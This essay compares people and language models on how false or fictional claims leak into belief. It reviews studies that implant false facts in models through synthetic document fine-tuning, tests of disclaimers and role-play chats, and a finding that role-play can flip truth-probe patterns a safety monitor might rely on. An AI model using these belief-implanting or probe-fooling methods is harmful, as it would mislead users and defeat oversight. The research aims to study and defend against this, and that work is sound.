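The Prima Facie View has two advantages over alief. It explains how imagination can permanently change a person's reactions, and it needs only associations, not a new kind of mental state. But it is about visual images, and Rivadulla-Duró chose evidence from outside fiction and pretense. The view applies easily to films. Martha Stewart, for example, has said that she stopped dating Anthony Hopkins after *The Silence of the Lambs* because she kept thinking of the cannibal he played. The view explains much less about the effect of a printed remark about the Atlantic, which a reader can understand without picturing anything related to the ocean's size.

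People couldn't use imagination to plan if nothing they imagined could affect what they believed. Myers, in *Imaginative Beliefs*, describes a woman who pictures pouring leftover soup into a container, concludes that it will fit and reaches for that container. Her image responds to her evidence and guides what she does, so Myers thinks it is a belief. Idle daydreams don't respond to evidence or guide action in this way, but The Prima Facie View holds that they have effects too, because associative memory can't distinguish them from careful planning.

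### Are people really so gullible?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks psychologists have greatly exaggerated how easily people believe things. His main argument is evolutionary. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers could exploit them, and listeners would soon be better off ignoring everyone. Since people benefit from talking to each other, they must have reasonably good ways to filter out falsehoods. Mercier thinks they compare claims with what they already know, consider whether a speaker is competent and honest, and respond to good arguments.

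He also points out that advertising and political campaigns usually change few minds, and that propaganda works poorly on people who already disagree with it. People who receive advice typically stay closer to their first opinion than they should. In Gilbert's experiments, students had no reason to doubt that a twyrin was a doctor and no knowledge to compare it with, so their errors are weak evidence of how people treat claims they can evaluate.

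The quiz experiments partly support Mercier. In the first narrator experiment, students didn't repeat most of the false facts, but they had probably forgotten some rather than rejected them, and only rejection would show vigilance. The students who gave up correct answers are a more serious problem for him, because their knowledge should have protected them. Mercier could reply that people have little reason to guard their beliefs about who invented the light bulb. That seems right, but he would then be conceding that people often accept incidental details unchecked, and those are the details where fiction most clearly affects belief.

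### Plausible claims and general warnings

Any account of how fiction leaks into belief should explain why readers absorb plausible errors more readily than implausible ones, and why telling them to expect errors has so little effect.

| Account | Plausible errors mislead more people | General warnings do little |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic belief | Readers reject implausible claims more easily | Readers must still reject each error separately |
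| Efficient memory | Plausible claims are more often worth accepting | Most claims still seem worth accepting, or cost too much to check |
| Practice or instruction | Practice predicts little about facts; realistic stories may teach more | No clear prediction |
| Images as perceptions | No clear prediction | Knowing that an image is invented doesn't stop it changing associations |
| Mercier's vigilance | Readers compare claims with what they know | Hard to explain unless the errors don't matter to readers |

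The automatic-belief and efficient-memory accounts both fit the two facts, but they predict different effects of spare attention. If belief is automatic and rejecting a claim takes effort, readers with more time or an easier text should reject more errors, but neither change helped in the story experiments. On the efficient-memory account, extra time helps only if readers have a reason to use it for checking, and readers did absorb fewer errors when researchers asked them to check.

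The arithmetic also shows how a sensible reader could ignore a warning. If a warning lowers someone's estimate of a story's accuracy from 95% to 85% and the threshold is 75%, accepting each plausible claim is still worthwhile. A claim that seemed only 20% likely was already below the threshold and stays there.

An experiment with a much stronger warning could distinguish between the two accounts. Researchers could truthfully tell readers that nine in ten of a story's claims about the world are false, and distract half of the readers while they read. If people can't help believing what they understand, the distracted readers should accept more of the false claims than the others. If acceptance is only a useful habit, distracted readers should be able to switch to assuming that claims are false, and their most common mistake would be rejecting the few true ones.

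## Do language models learn false claims that were marked as false or pretended?

Language models learn false claims from training documents that clearly label them as false, at least when the claims are plausible. They learn such claims much less from training on conversations in which they have to pretend the claims are true. In ordinary use, reading an obvious story seems to affect what a model treats as true less than taking part in a role-play does, though the evidence for this is more limited.

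A language model can encounter false or fictional text in the current conversation or in training. Text in a conversation affects only the model's replies in that conversation. Training text changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, so its effects carry over into later conversations.

After training, researchers can ask about a claim in a fresh conversation that doesn't include the label or story, so a false answer is fairly easy to interpret. A false answer is harder to interpret when the story or game is still part of the conversation, because the model may just be continuing it.

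### Training on documents about a false claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how thoroughly a model can absorb a false claim. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on many generated documents that treat the claim as true. For each claim, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. Another model then turned the description into news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents.

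Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public. The researchers usually trained it on one claim at a time, using 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) each and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 claims of four kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| An event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
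| An event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| A subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| An egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The documents in the main experiments didn't label their claims as false or pretended, so a model that absorbed the claims was misinformed, and its errors weren't leakage. These experiments still provide a baseline, because they show how much models absorbed without a label.

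One of the false claims was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the trained model about this directly, and also had it write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. In such tasks, the model usually gave answers that fit the false claims, except for some of the egregious claims. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles made these answers only slightly less common.

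The model learned the egregious claims less robustly. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

Slocum and colleagues say that a model "believes" a claim if it uses the claim widely, defends it when challenged and represents it internally much as it represents what it learned in its original training. A model can pass these tests without having beliefs as people do, and the question of leakage doesn't depend on whether it has them.

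### Disclaimers on every document

In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues tested putting a disclaimer at the top of every document. The short version was a one-sentence warning that the document was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false description and identified which parts of it were untrue. A third labelled the document a fake from "Makebelievistan".

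The disclaimers reduced what the model learned from egregious claims, but for more plausible claims the frame reduction (the share of a plain assertion's effect that the disclaimers removed) was close to zero.

The model could understand the disclaimers. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily found the disclaimer and recognised that the documents were false. The experiment doesn't show whether the model fails to use this ability during training, or uses it and learns the content anyway.

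Other clues didn't stop models from learning the claims either. Before training, Llama rated the documents on most subjects as very likely to be written by a model, and it still learned from them. After training, it rated documents about the claim it had been trained on as more realistic than before, and for some plausible claims as more realistic than ordinary web pages. The researchers also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining synthetic document fine-tuning, then used the technique on it. It learned the false claims just as readily.

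Language models may learn claims marked as false because training rewards them for predicting the next token correctly, whether or not the sentence is true. If a document discusses baking at 450°F for several hundred words, learning the claim helps the model predict those words, with or without a disclaimer at the top.

Absurd claims may be different because so much of the original training contradicts them. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to a false answer before it was trained on the claim was a good predictor of how well it would learn the claim. That probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures. A disclaimer may make a difference only when the claim is already hard to learn.

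These tests are more about labels for falsity than labels for fiction, since none of the disclaimers presented the documents as a novel or short story. An informal experiment by gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, suggests that the wording matters. gabeorosan reports that a flat statement that the document was false had little effect on what a model learned, but that the model learned significantly less when the notice credited the text to a known fiction author or said that a credible expert denied the claim. The notices were about the same length.

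gabeorosan's explanation is that models have often met novels with named authors and experts who rebut claims, whereas documents that begin by announcing their own falsity are unnatural. That is a reasonable guess, and if it is right, the disclaimers in the appendix underestimate what a more natural label could do. But this is a brief forum report that needs replication.

### Why did pretending work better?

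Slocum and colleagues also trained the model on chats between a user and an assistant. Each chat began with a system prompt, the background instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The prompt described the claim, stated that it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true, which the assistant in the chat then did. When the researchers removed the prompt and questioned the trained model normally, its answers no longer matched the false claim, even when the claim was plausible.

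Neither the chat format nor the instruction to pretend was enough to produce this result alone. When the chats contained only a notice that the claims were false, the model still learned the plausible ones. Putting the instruction to pretend at the top of an ordinary document stopped the model from learning egregious claims, but didn't completely stop it from learning the others.

The researchers suggest that training on the chats changed a part of the model that handles role-play, but not the part that normally produces truthful answers. A model that processes the chats as role-play could then learn their content without changing its answers outside role-play. This is only a hypothesis, because these tests measured the model's answers and not which parts of it had changed.

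Alternatively, the chats may have given the model little to learn. The prompt already contained the whole false description, and a model that can follow instructions could use it to predict the assistant's replies without storing the claim in its weights. The longer disclaimers also summarized the claim, and the model still learned it, but these disclaimers were mostly at the top of documents, where the model may be less likely to treat them as instructions.

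Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model on chats with the same description in the prompt but no instruction to pretend. If the model still didn't learn the claim, the role-play hypothesis wouldn't be needed to explain the result.

A marker can also fail to keep a model from accepting a claim elsewhere because the training data has no examples without the marker. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained models on documents, each preceded by a prompt that stated the document's claim inside a special tag. They wanted the model to accept whatever claim was in the tag and otherwise behave normally. When they trained on these documents alone, the effect carried over to prompts without the tag, at a rate of 0.56 even with the gentlest training setting. They then added ordinary questions that the original model had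 answered, some without the tag.

Their tag presented claims as facts rather than warning against them, but disclaimers may fail for a similar reason. Every document about the 450°F cakes had a disclaimer, so none showed the model how to answer a question about cakes that comes without one. The pretend chats had no such examples either, but there the model could already tell the difference between answering a question and following an instruction to pretend.

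### Do models trust some sources more than others?

In 2024, Krasheninnikov and colleagues reported evidence that language models learn during training which kinds of document are reliable, and then learn more from those than from others. They called this implicit meta-learning.

Slocum and colleagues found little evidence of a related effect. They rewrote their documents to include famous and credible people and institutions, invented but believable ones, or none. The model learned the false claims equally well from all three versions. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced learning on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the loss of apparent authority may not be the reason. Learning depended much more on whether the documents stated the claim clearly and agreed with each other.

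The two results may be compatible. Each version of the Slocum documents used only one kind of source, so the model couldn't learn from them that one kind was right more often than another. It could rely only on any trust in famous institutions it had learned earlier. The newer result therefore doesn't rule out that models can learn to trust reliable sources. It does suggest that respectable names add little to a false claim's influence, so leaving them out offers little protection.

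### Telling real things from invented ones

Training on false claims can also change how a model treats things the documents never mention. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional and measured the probability of each answer. Some of the things were real, such as the mineral olivine. Others were names the researchers had invented, such as the mineral "orrenite". They scored each model by how well it separated the two:

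reality separation = average probability of "real" for real things − average probability of "real" for invented things

A perfect score is 1, and a model that can't tell the difference scores 0. The original model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.946 − 0.008 = 0.938. The researchers then trained 25 copies of it, each on 10,000 documents about a single false claim. The copies averaged 0.963 − 0.343 = 0.620.

Nearly all of the decline came from the trained models becoming much more likely to treat unfamiliar names as referring to real things. They still recognised things that were real, and they did better with famous fiction such as Hogwarts and Darth Vader, where separation fell only from 0.992 to 0.925.

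This is a side effect of training on confident descriptions of things that don't exist, not leakage from labelled fiction, because the documents presented their claims as true. The effect doesn't simply grow with the number of falsehoods. A model trained with the special tag on documents about roughly a thousand claims scored 0.842 on the invented names, better than the models trained on one claim each. The tag may have helped, but that model's training also included some true claims and ordinary chats, which could have kept its responses to invented names closer to normal.

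A smaller forum study, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, found a related change inside two Llama models. It used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity how strongly the model represents a statement as true. In the larger model, the gap between the probe's average scores for plainly true and plainly false statements was 0.88 before training. After training on one of three egregious claims, the gap fell to between 0.67 and 0.78.

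Training the larger model on travel bookings or ordinary helpful conversations left the gap almost unchanged, but training on mathematics problems narrowed it to 0.75. The mathematics problems weren't false, so false training data can't be the only thing that narrows the gap. Any sharp change of subject may disturb how a model represents truth.

### Pretending during a conversation

A model can answer as if a false claim were true without having learned it. Slocum and colleagues took a model that had not been trained on a false claim, described the claim to it, and told it to pretend that the description was true. The model's answers to direct questions fitted the description, but it mostly abandoned the claim when the researchers also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The earlier answers weren't leakage, because the researchers had asked for them.

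Models can also keep track of where a claim came from. Before any training, Sutradhar and Roger's model presented a false claim from its prompt as its own knowledge in only 9% of responses to simple questions. When it used such a claim, it almost always said the claim came from the prompt, even though the prompt presented it as fact. In another test, a user told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted the claim, and the model stood by the claim throughout in fewer than 1% of conversations.

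Longer role-plays have a larger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B transcripts of two conversations it had never had, formatted as though it had written the assistant's side. In one, the assistant discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, the assistant begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The researchers then asked the model yes-or-no questions.

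| Subject of the questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not applicable |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not applicable | 0% |

The conversations mostly reduced accuracy on the subjects they discussed and had almost no effect on general facts. The chakra result is clearer than the result for questions such as whether a model has subjective experiences, because the right answers to those questions are open to dispute.

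The researchers also examined the model's internal activity. Using general questions, they found a pattern that distinguished true answers from false ones, then checked whether it held up as the conversation went on. For questions about the conversation's subject, the pattern reversed, so false answers looked true. A safety monitor that relied on such a pattern would have misclassified those answers.

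Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, not as a change in what the model knows. The pattern flipped back and forth as Gemma took each side of another conversation, in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. When the researchers added to the chakra conversation an exchange in which the assistant criticises its earlier claims, the pattern moved part of the way back. These reversals fit the role-play interpretation, because a real change in what the model knows would presumably be steadier.

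If this interpretation is right, the 0% result is weak evidence about leakage. The questions came directly after the conversation, and nothing indicated that the role-play was over, so Gemma may have been answering in character. The conversations also weren't labeled as fiction. In a fairer test, researchers would tell the model that the role-play was over, ask for truthful answers, and compare them with answers from a model that had read the same claims as plain assertions.

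The stories were closer to being clearly labelled as fiction than the role-plays were. In these conversations, a user asked for a science-fiction story and the assistant wrote one. A story about a civilisation living inside the sun hardly changed the internal pattern. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, with the same name as the model reading it, changed the pattern somewhat more, but still much less than the role-plays did.

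Obvious fiction in a conversation therefore seems to leak less than disclaimed documents in training. But the test used only two stories, and the comparison with training is loose because Gemma read each story once, whereas Llama trained on tens of thousands of documents supporting the same claim.

### Stories about AI

Developers have begun adding synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI to training data to influence how models behave. The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* cites work by Geodesic and by Anthropic, and accepts that Geodesic's training gave models a more positive character that lasted through later training. It suggests that more capable models may recognise the stories as fabrications and come to distrust the people who wrote them. A commenter replied that there is no evidence for this, and recommended telling models openly that the stories are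 synthetic, doubting that this would weaken their effect. The disclaimer experiments give some support to the view that labelled stories would still work, but they tested factual claims rather than conduct, and used about 20 million tokens of synthetic text per claim, compared with the 11 billion the post gives for this kind of training. If labelled stories do improve a model's behaviour, they will have had the influence developers wanted even though the model could recognise the events as invented.

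## Is the leakage in language models unusual by human standards?

Language models resemble people in at least one respect, since a general warning does little to stop either from absorbing plausible false claims. Models seem less like people in that they learn almost nothing from conversations in which they only pretend. Both comparisons are uncertain because researchers have tested people and models in very different ways.

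### Why the raw percentages mislead

Students in the first narrator experiment read each false fact once and repeated 36.5% of them. Trained models can give false answers far more often, but they are also trained on far more text about each claim. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents about a claim, and false answers typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. A person would need roughly 50 to 250 hours to read that much. We don't know what people would believe after reading about one false fact for 50 hours, even with a warning on every page.

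The percentages also measure different things. The 36.5% is an average over 72 people. If a single model scored 36.5%, it might give each false answer about a third of the time, or it might have fully learned about a third of the claims and none of the others.

Delay affects people and models differently. Students have to answer the quiz from memory, but a model can still consult the whole story if it is in the same conversation. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat an average of about seven digits in order, while every model could repeat 20, and the models were nearly perfect on the other tasks too.

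Models can still forget where something in a conversation came from. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) had six models read some word pairs and complete others, then say who had supplied each word. The models always recognised their own words when asked immediately. When asked after a whole block of pairs, they correctly attributed 66% of the words they had read and 48% of their own, and guessing would get about half right. People doing similar tasks also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they saw. Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both studies, so the same model can remember content very well and its sources poorly.

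The stories also mostly filled gaps in the students' knowledge, whereas most of the claims used to train models contradict something the models have already learned. The closest human comparison is with readers who answered correctly before reading the story.

The form of the question can matter even more. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 for each false capital. The trained models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time. The models then answered seven yes-or-no questions about which groups of cities included the capital, and a fixed rule picked a city from their answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on the true capitals.

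Part of that contrast comes from the game's design, because the rule can correct one wrong answer. But people are inconsistent too. Many of the warehouse-fire students kept mentioning the paint and gas, though few named them as the cause.

Studies of people and studies of models also treat missing answers differently. A student who leaves a question blank counts as not repeating the error, whereas Slocum and colleagues discarded ambiguous answers and refusals. When asked about events after its training data ended, the original model declined to answer about half the time, and the trained models declined about 20% of the time. Suppose a model gives 40 false answers, 10 true ones and 50 refusals. Its error rate is 80% if we discard the refusals and 40% if we count them.

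The baseline should be a model given the same training without the false claim. Tian and Rizoiu found that a model trained on false capitals scored 4.39 points lower on a broad knowledge test than it had before that training. But it scored only 0.31 points lower than a copy trained on the same text with the true capitals, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the extra training rather than from the false capitals.

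Frames also differ in how much they specify. The longer disclaimers that Slocum and colleagues used told the reader which sentences were wrong, which a fiction label on a novel doesn't do. The style of the text may matter too. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) found that narrative misinformation misled models more on tasks that required reasoning, while formal misinformation misled them more when they only had to match facts. Comparing people reading stories with models reading textbook passages would therefore confuse the effect of the reader with the effect of the style.

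### Measuring what the frame removes

Frame reduction, used earlier for retractions, avoids some of these problems because it compares people with people and models with models. For rates of false answers, it is:

R = 1 − (F − N) ÷ (A − N)

F is the rate of false answers after a framed claim, A is the rate after the same claim stated plainly, and N is the rate after neutral text. If R is 0, the frame made no difference. If R is 1, the frame removed the claim's whole effect. If R is negative, the framed claim led to more false answers than the plain one.

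None of the narrator experiments presented the same errors as plain fact, but we can treat the unreliable narrator as a frame and the reliable narrator as a plain assertion. For the first experiment, this gives R = 1 − (0.323 − 0.046) ÷ (0.406 − 0.046), or about 0.23. The table includes estimates for the other two experiments as well.

| Experiment | Reliable narrator (A) | Unreliable narrator (F) | Baseline (N) | R |
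|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, written answers | 40.6% | 32.3% | 4.6% | 0.23 |
| Second, written answers | 53.4% | 39.4% | about 3.3%, estimated | 0.28 |
| Third, true or false | 70.9% | 57.6% | 41.9%, from other facts | 0.46 |

The substitution is imperfect because both narrators were fictional, so R here measures the effect of unreliability, not of the fiction label. The first baseline also pools neutral sentences from both kinds of narrator. R is also imprecise because it divides one uncertain difference by another. A rough calculation for the first experiment puts the true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.45.

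The third experiment's higher R doesn't necessarily mean that its readers were more discerning. The unreliable narrator lowered false answers by about 13 points, much as in the second experiment. But the baseline is higher on a true-or-false test, so the same 13 points are a larger share of what remains above it. We should therefore compare R only between tests of the same form.

For models, R can only be approximate because Slocum and colleagues charted the disclaimer results without giving exact rates. With disclaimers, R was close to 0 for every kind of claim except egregious falsehoods. With pretend chats, R was close to 1 for all four kinds.

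The estimate for events after the training data ended is the least reliable. The original model often gave the false answer anyway, because the invented events were plausible. That makes A − N small, so a slight error in any of the rates would change R greatly.

The values near 0 may also understate the effect of disclaimers. Suppose a disclaimer cancels three-quarters of what a model learns from each document. Then 40,000 labelled documents, the usual number in these experiments, would teach it as much as 10,000 plain ones. But 10,000 plain documents were already enough to produce a high rate of false answers about plausible claims, so R would be close to 0 even though the disclaimer had worked fairly well. For egregious claims, the rate kept rising with more documents, so the same disclaimer would visibly lower it. This could partly explain why disclaimers seemed to work only on egregious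 claims. Researchers could check by repeating the test with fewer documents.

### Which results look human?

| Verdict | Models | People | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | General disclaimers hardly reduce learning of plausible claims | General warnings hardly reduce the errors readers take from stories | So many documents may hide a partial effect |
| Possibly unusual | Training on pretend chats hardly changes ordinary answers | Some actors report keeping a character's attitudes | The human evidence is about attitudes, not facts |
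| Possibly unusual | Models easily recognise a disclaimer but learn the claim anyway | Most students noticed a retraction but still used the claim | Models had the document in front of them, while students relied on memory |
| Not yet comparable | Emotion, sympathetic magic and memory for one's own past | Well studied, with some effects disputed | No measure clearly means the same thing for both |

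In the first row, only the outcomes are similar. Readers may ignore a warning because checking every sentence takes effort, whereas a model in training has no obvious reason to save effort.

Language models can recognise a disclaimer and still learn the claim it denies, and the warehouse students showed something similar. A longer disclaimer that identifies what is false without supplying the truth is much like a bare retraction, which had little effect on the students, so an R near 0 isn't far from the human result. Learning of another cause for the fire did help the students, so the difference from people would be clearer if a disclaimer that gave the right baking temperature still had no effect on a model.

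People and models may differ more in what they remember about the source. Readers of the Atlantic stories generally knew that their answers came from the stories. Slocum and colleagues told trained models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. Models trained by the researchers' final method could almost never identify the claim on the first attempt. Models trained by some less careful methods mentioned it more often, but they did so about as often when told that the information was true, so their answers were no sign that they remembered the claim as doubtful. However, the documents in this test had no disclaimers, so the models had no warning to remember.

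In conversation, models take account of sources, but erratically. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) changed "learned" to "someone said" in otherwise identical information. Models then adjusted their probabilities less, as they should, but also moved them in the wrong direction more often. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a predictor recommended one answer to a four-option question. Two models shifted toward that answer even when the prompt said the predictor was right 0% of the time, which was a good reason to rule the answer out.

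People seem to be steadier than models, at least in one direct comparison. Turkish has verb endings that indicate how a speaker came to know something. *Hearsay or Fact?* describes a 2026 study by Karakaş and Şimşek that used these endings to test whether people and models take a source's credibility into account. People did so consistently, while the effect in models was unstable and often reversed. The readers in the narrator experiments also adjusted in the right direction, though not by much.

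The last row of the table would be hard to fill in even with more experiments. A model can write that it is frightened, but there is no agreed way to tell whether anything in it corresponds to fear. It could say which of two cups it would prefer, but it can't drink from either, and its answer may just repeat what it has read about the cyanide experiment. It also has no childhood to misremember. The nearest equivalent is its record of what it wrote earlier in a conversation, which Ranjan and colleagues tested.

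### Are human rates the right standard?

The human results help explain what models do. If people also absorb plausible claims despite a general warning, the same behaviour in a model isn't good evidence that it has no grasp of truth or can't understand the warning.

One can also argue that a model need only be as reliable as what people would otherwise use, which is often their own memory or a friend's. By that standard, models sometimes do well. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) compared people and models on popular misconceptions, such as the idea that everyone is either left-brained or right-brained. The models' training data probably includes many texts that repeat these myths and many that refute them, so models evidently don't believe every claim that is repeated often in their training data.

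The case against judging language models by the human standard is that many people consult the same model. Readers of a novel make different mistakes, so someone who remembers that the Pacific is the largest ocean can correct a friend who doesn't. If a model has learned the wrong answer, nearly everyone who asks will get it, and people who need to ask are the least likely to notice the error.

The excuse for human carelessness also becomes weaker as more people rely on the answer. For one reader, checking a claim is worth the effort c only if c is less than the expected harm from errors, (1 − p) × h. If n people will rely on the claim and one check serves them all, the condition becomes:

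c < n × (1 − p) × h

In the earlier example of a 90% accurate novel, that harm was 0.3 per claim for one reader. If a model passed the claim to 10,000 people, the total harm would be 3,000, which would justify up to that much effort to check it. It can therefore be sensible for a reader to leave a claim unchecked but negligent for the developer of a widely used system to do so.

A developer can correct a model once for everybody, which is impossible with the readers of a novel. A defender of the human standard could point to this advantage, but it helps only if somebody discovers the error, and plausible errors are the hardest to discover. So human rates seem reasonable for judging whether a model's behaviour is strange, but not for deciding how much leakage to accept. That should depend on what people use the model for and how much harm a mistake would do. For example, a wrong dose in a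 hospital matters much more than a wrong date in a pub quiz, even if people make both mistakes equally often.

### An experiment with people and models

No study seems to have tested people and models on the same false facts from labelled fiction, but there are partial precedents. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) designed an experiment on the illusory truth effect for both people and GPT-3, an early language model. Participants rated statements either for truth or for some other quality, because repetition might raise all ratings, not only those for truth. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) made a similar comparison and found that the effects of repetition differed between models. An experiment on stories should also include ratings of qualities other than truth.

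It would also need new stories and obscure facts, because models have probably read about the Atlantic example. Each fact would appear in a misleading and a neutral version. The misleading version would come with one of several frames: a statement that the text is factual, a fiction label, a general warning, a note identifying the error, or a note that also gives the right answer. The wording would otherwise be identical. People and models would answer the questions beforehand, and the final quiz would leave out the frame and allow blank answers. They would then do a practical task that depends on the same facts.

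One group of models would read a story in conversation, do an unrelated task and take the quiz. Another group could answer using only notes. Wang and colleagues tested a method like this, in which a model saves up to four short entries and then loses access to the original text. The method made the models' scores more like people's, though the models didn't always forget the same kinds of thing as people. Researchers could check the notes to see whether a model had recorded that the story was fiction.

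Other models would train on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 texts about each fact, while people would read one, three or ten over several days. Researchers should vary the number of different texts separately from the number of readings, because Slocum and colleagues found that repeating a smaller set of texts worked well for plausible claims but less well for egregious ones. They could then find the amount of reading at which the plain version raised false answers by, say, 30 points in both people and models, and compare R there. This would also avoid using so many documents that they hide a partial effect.

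Tian and Rizoiu's study of false claims about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires shows how the training could work. In New South Wales, 183 people faced legal action, and police charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The researchers trained models on the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text, then asked them for summaries and opinions about the fires. The claim that there had been arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected versions and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

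These results don't give a frame reduction, because a corrected post isn't the same as a false post with a disclaimer. Adding a group trained on false posts with disclaimers would provide one. If that group made the claim in 12 of 36 answers, R would be 1 − (12 − 1) ÷ (15 − 1), or about 0.21, close to the result for the first narrator experiment.

Each condition needs many separately trained models, just as it needs many people. The three models trained in the same way on the false posts gave 12 answers each and made the arson claim in 5, 2 and 8 of them, so testing only one model could have been misleading. A repeat of the first narrator experiment would need roughly 300 students instead of 72 to estimate R to within about 0.1 either way.

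To test pretending, people would play a character who believes the false fact and answer a partner's questions in that role, while models would be trained on similar conversations. Both would later take the quiz as themselves. If the people gave more false answers than a neutral group and the models didn't, the models would be better than people at keeping pretence separate from their ordinary answers. If neither the people nor the models gave more false answers, the models' ability to keep the two separate would no longer look unusual.
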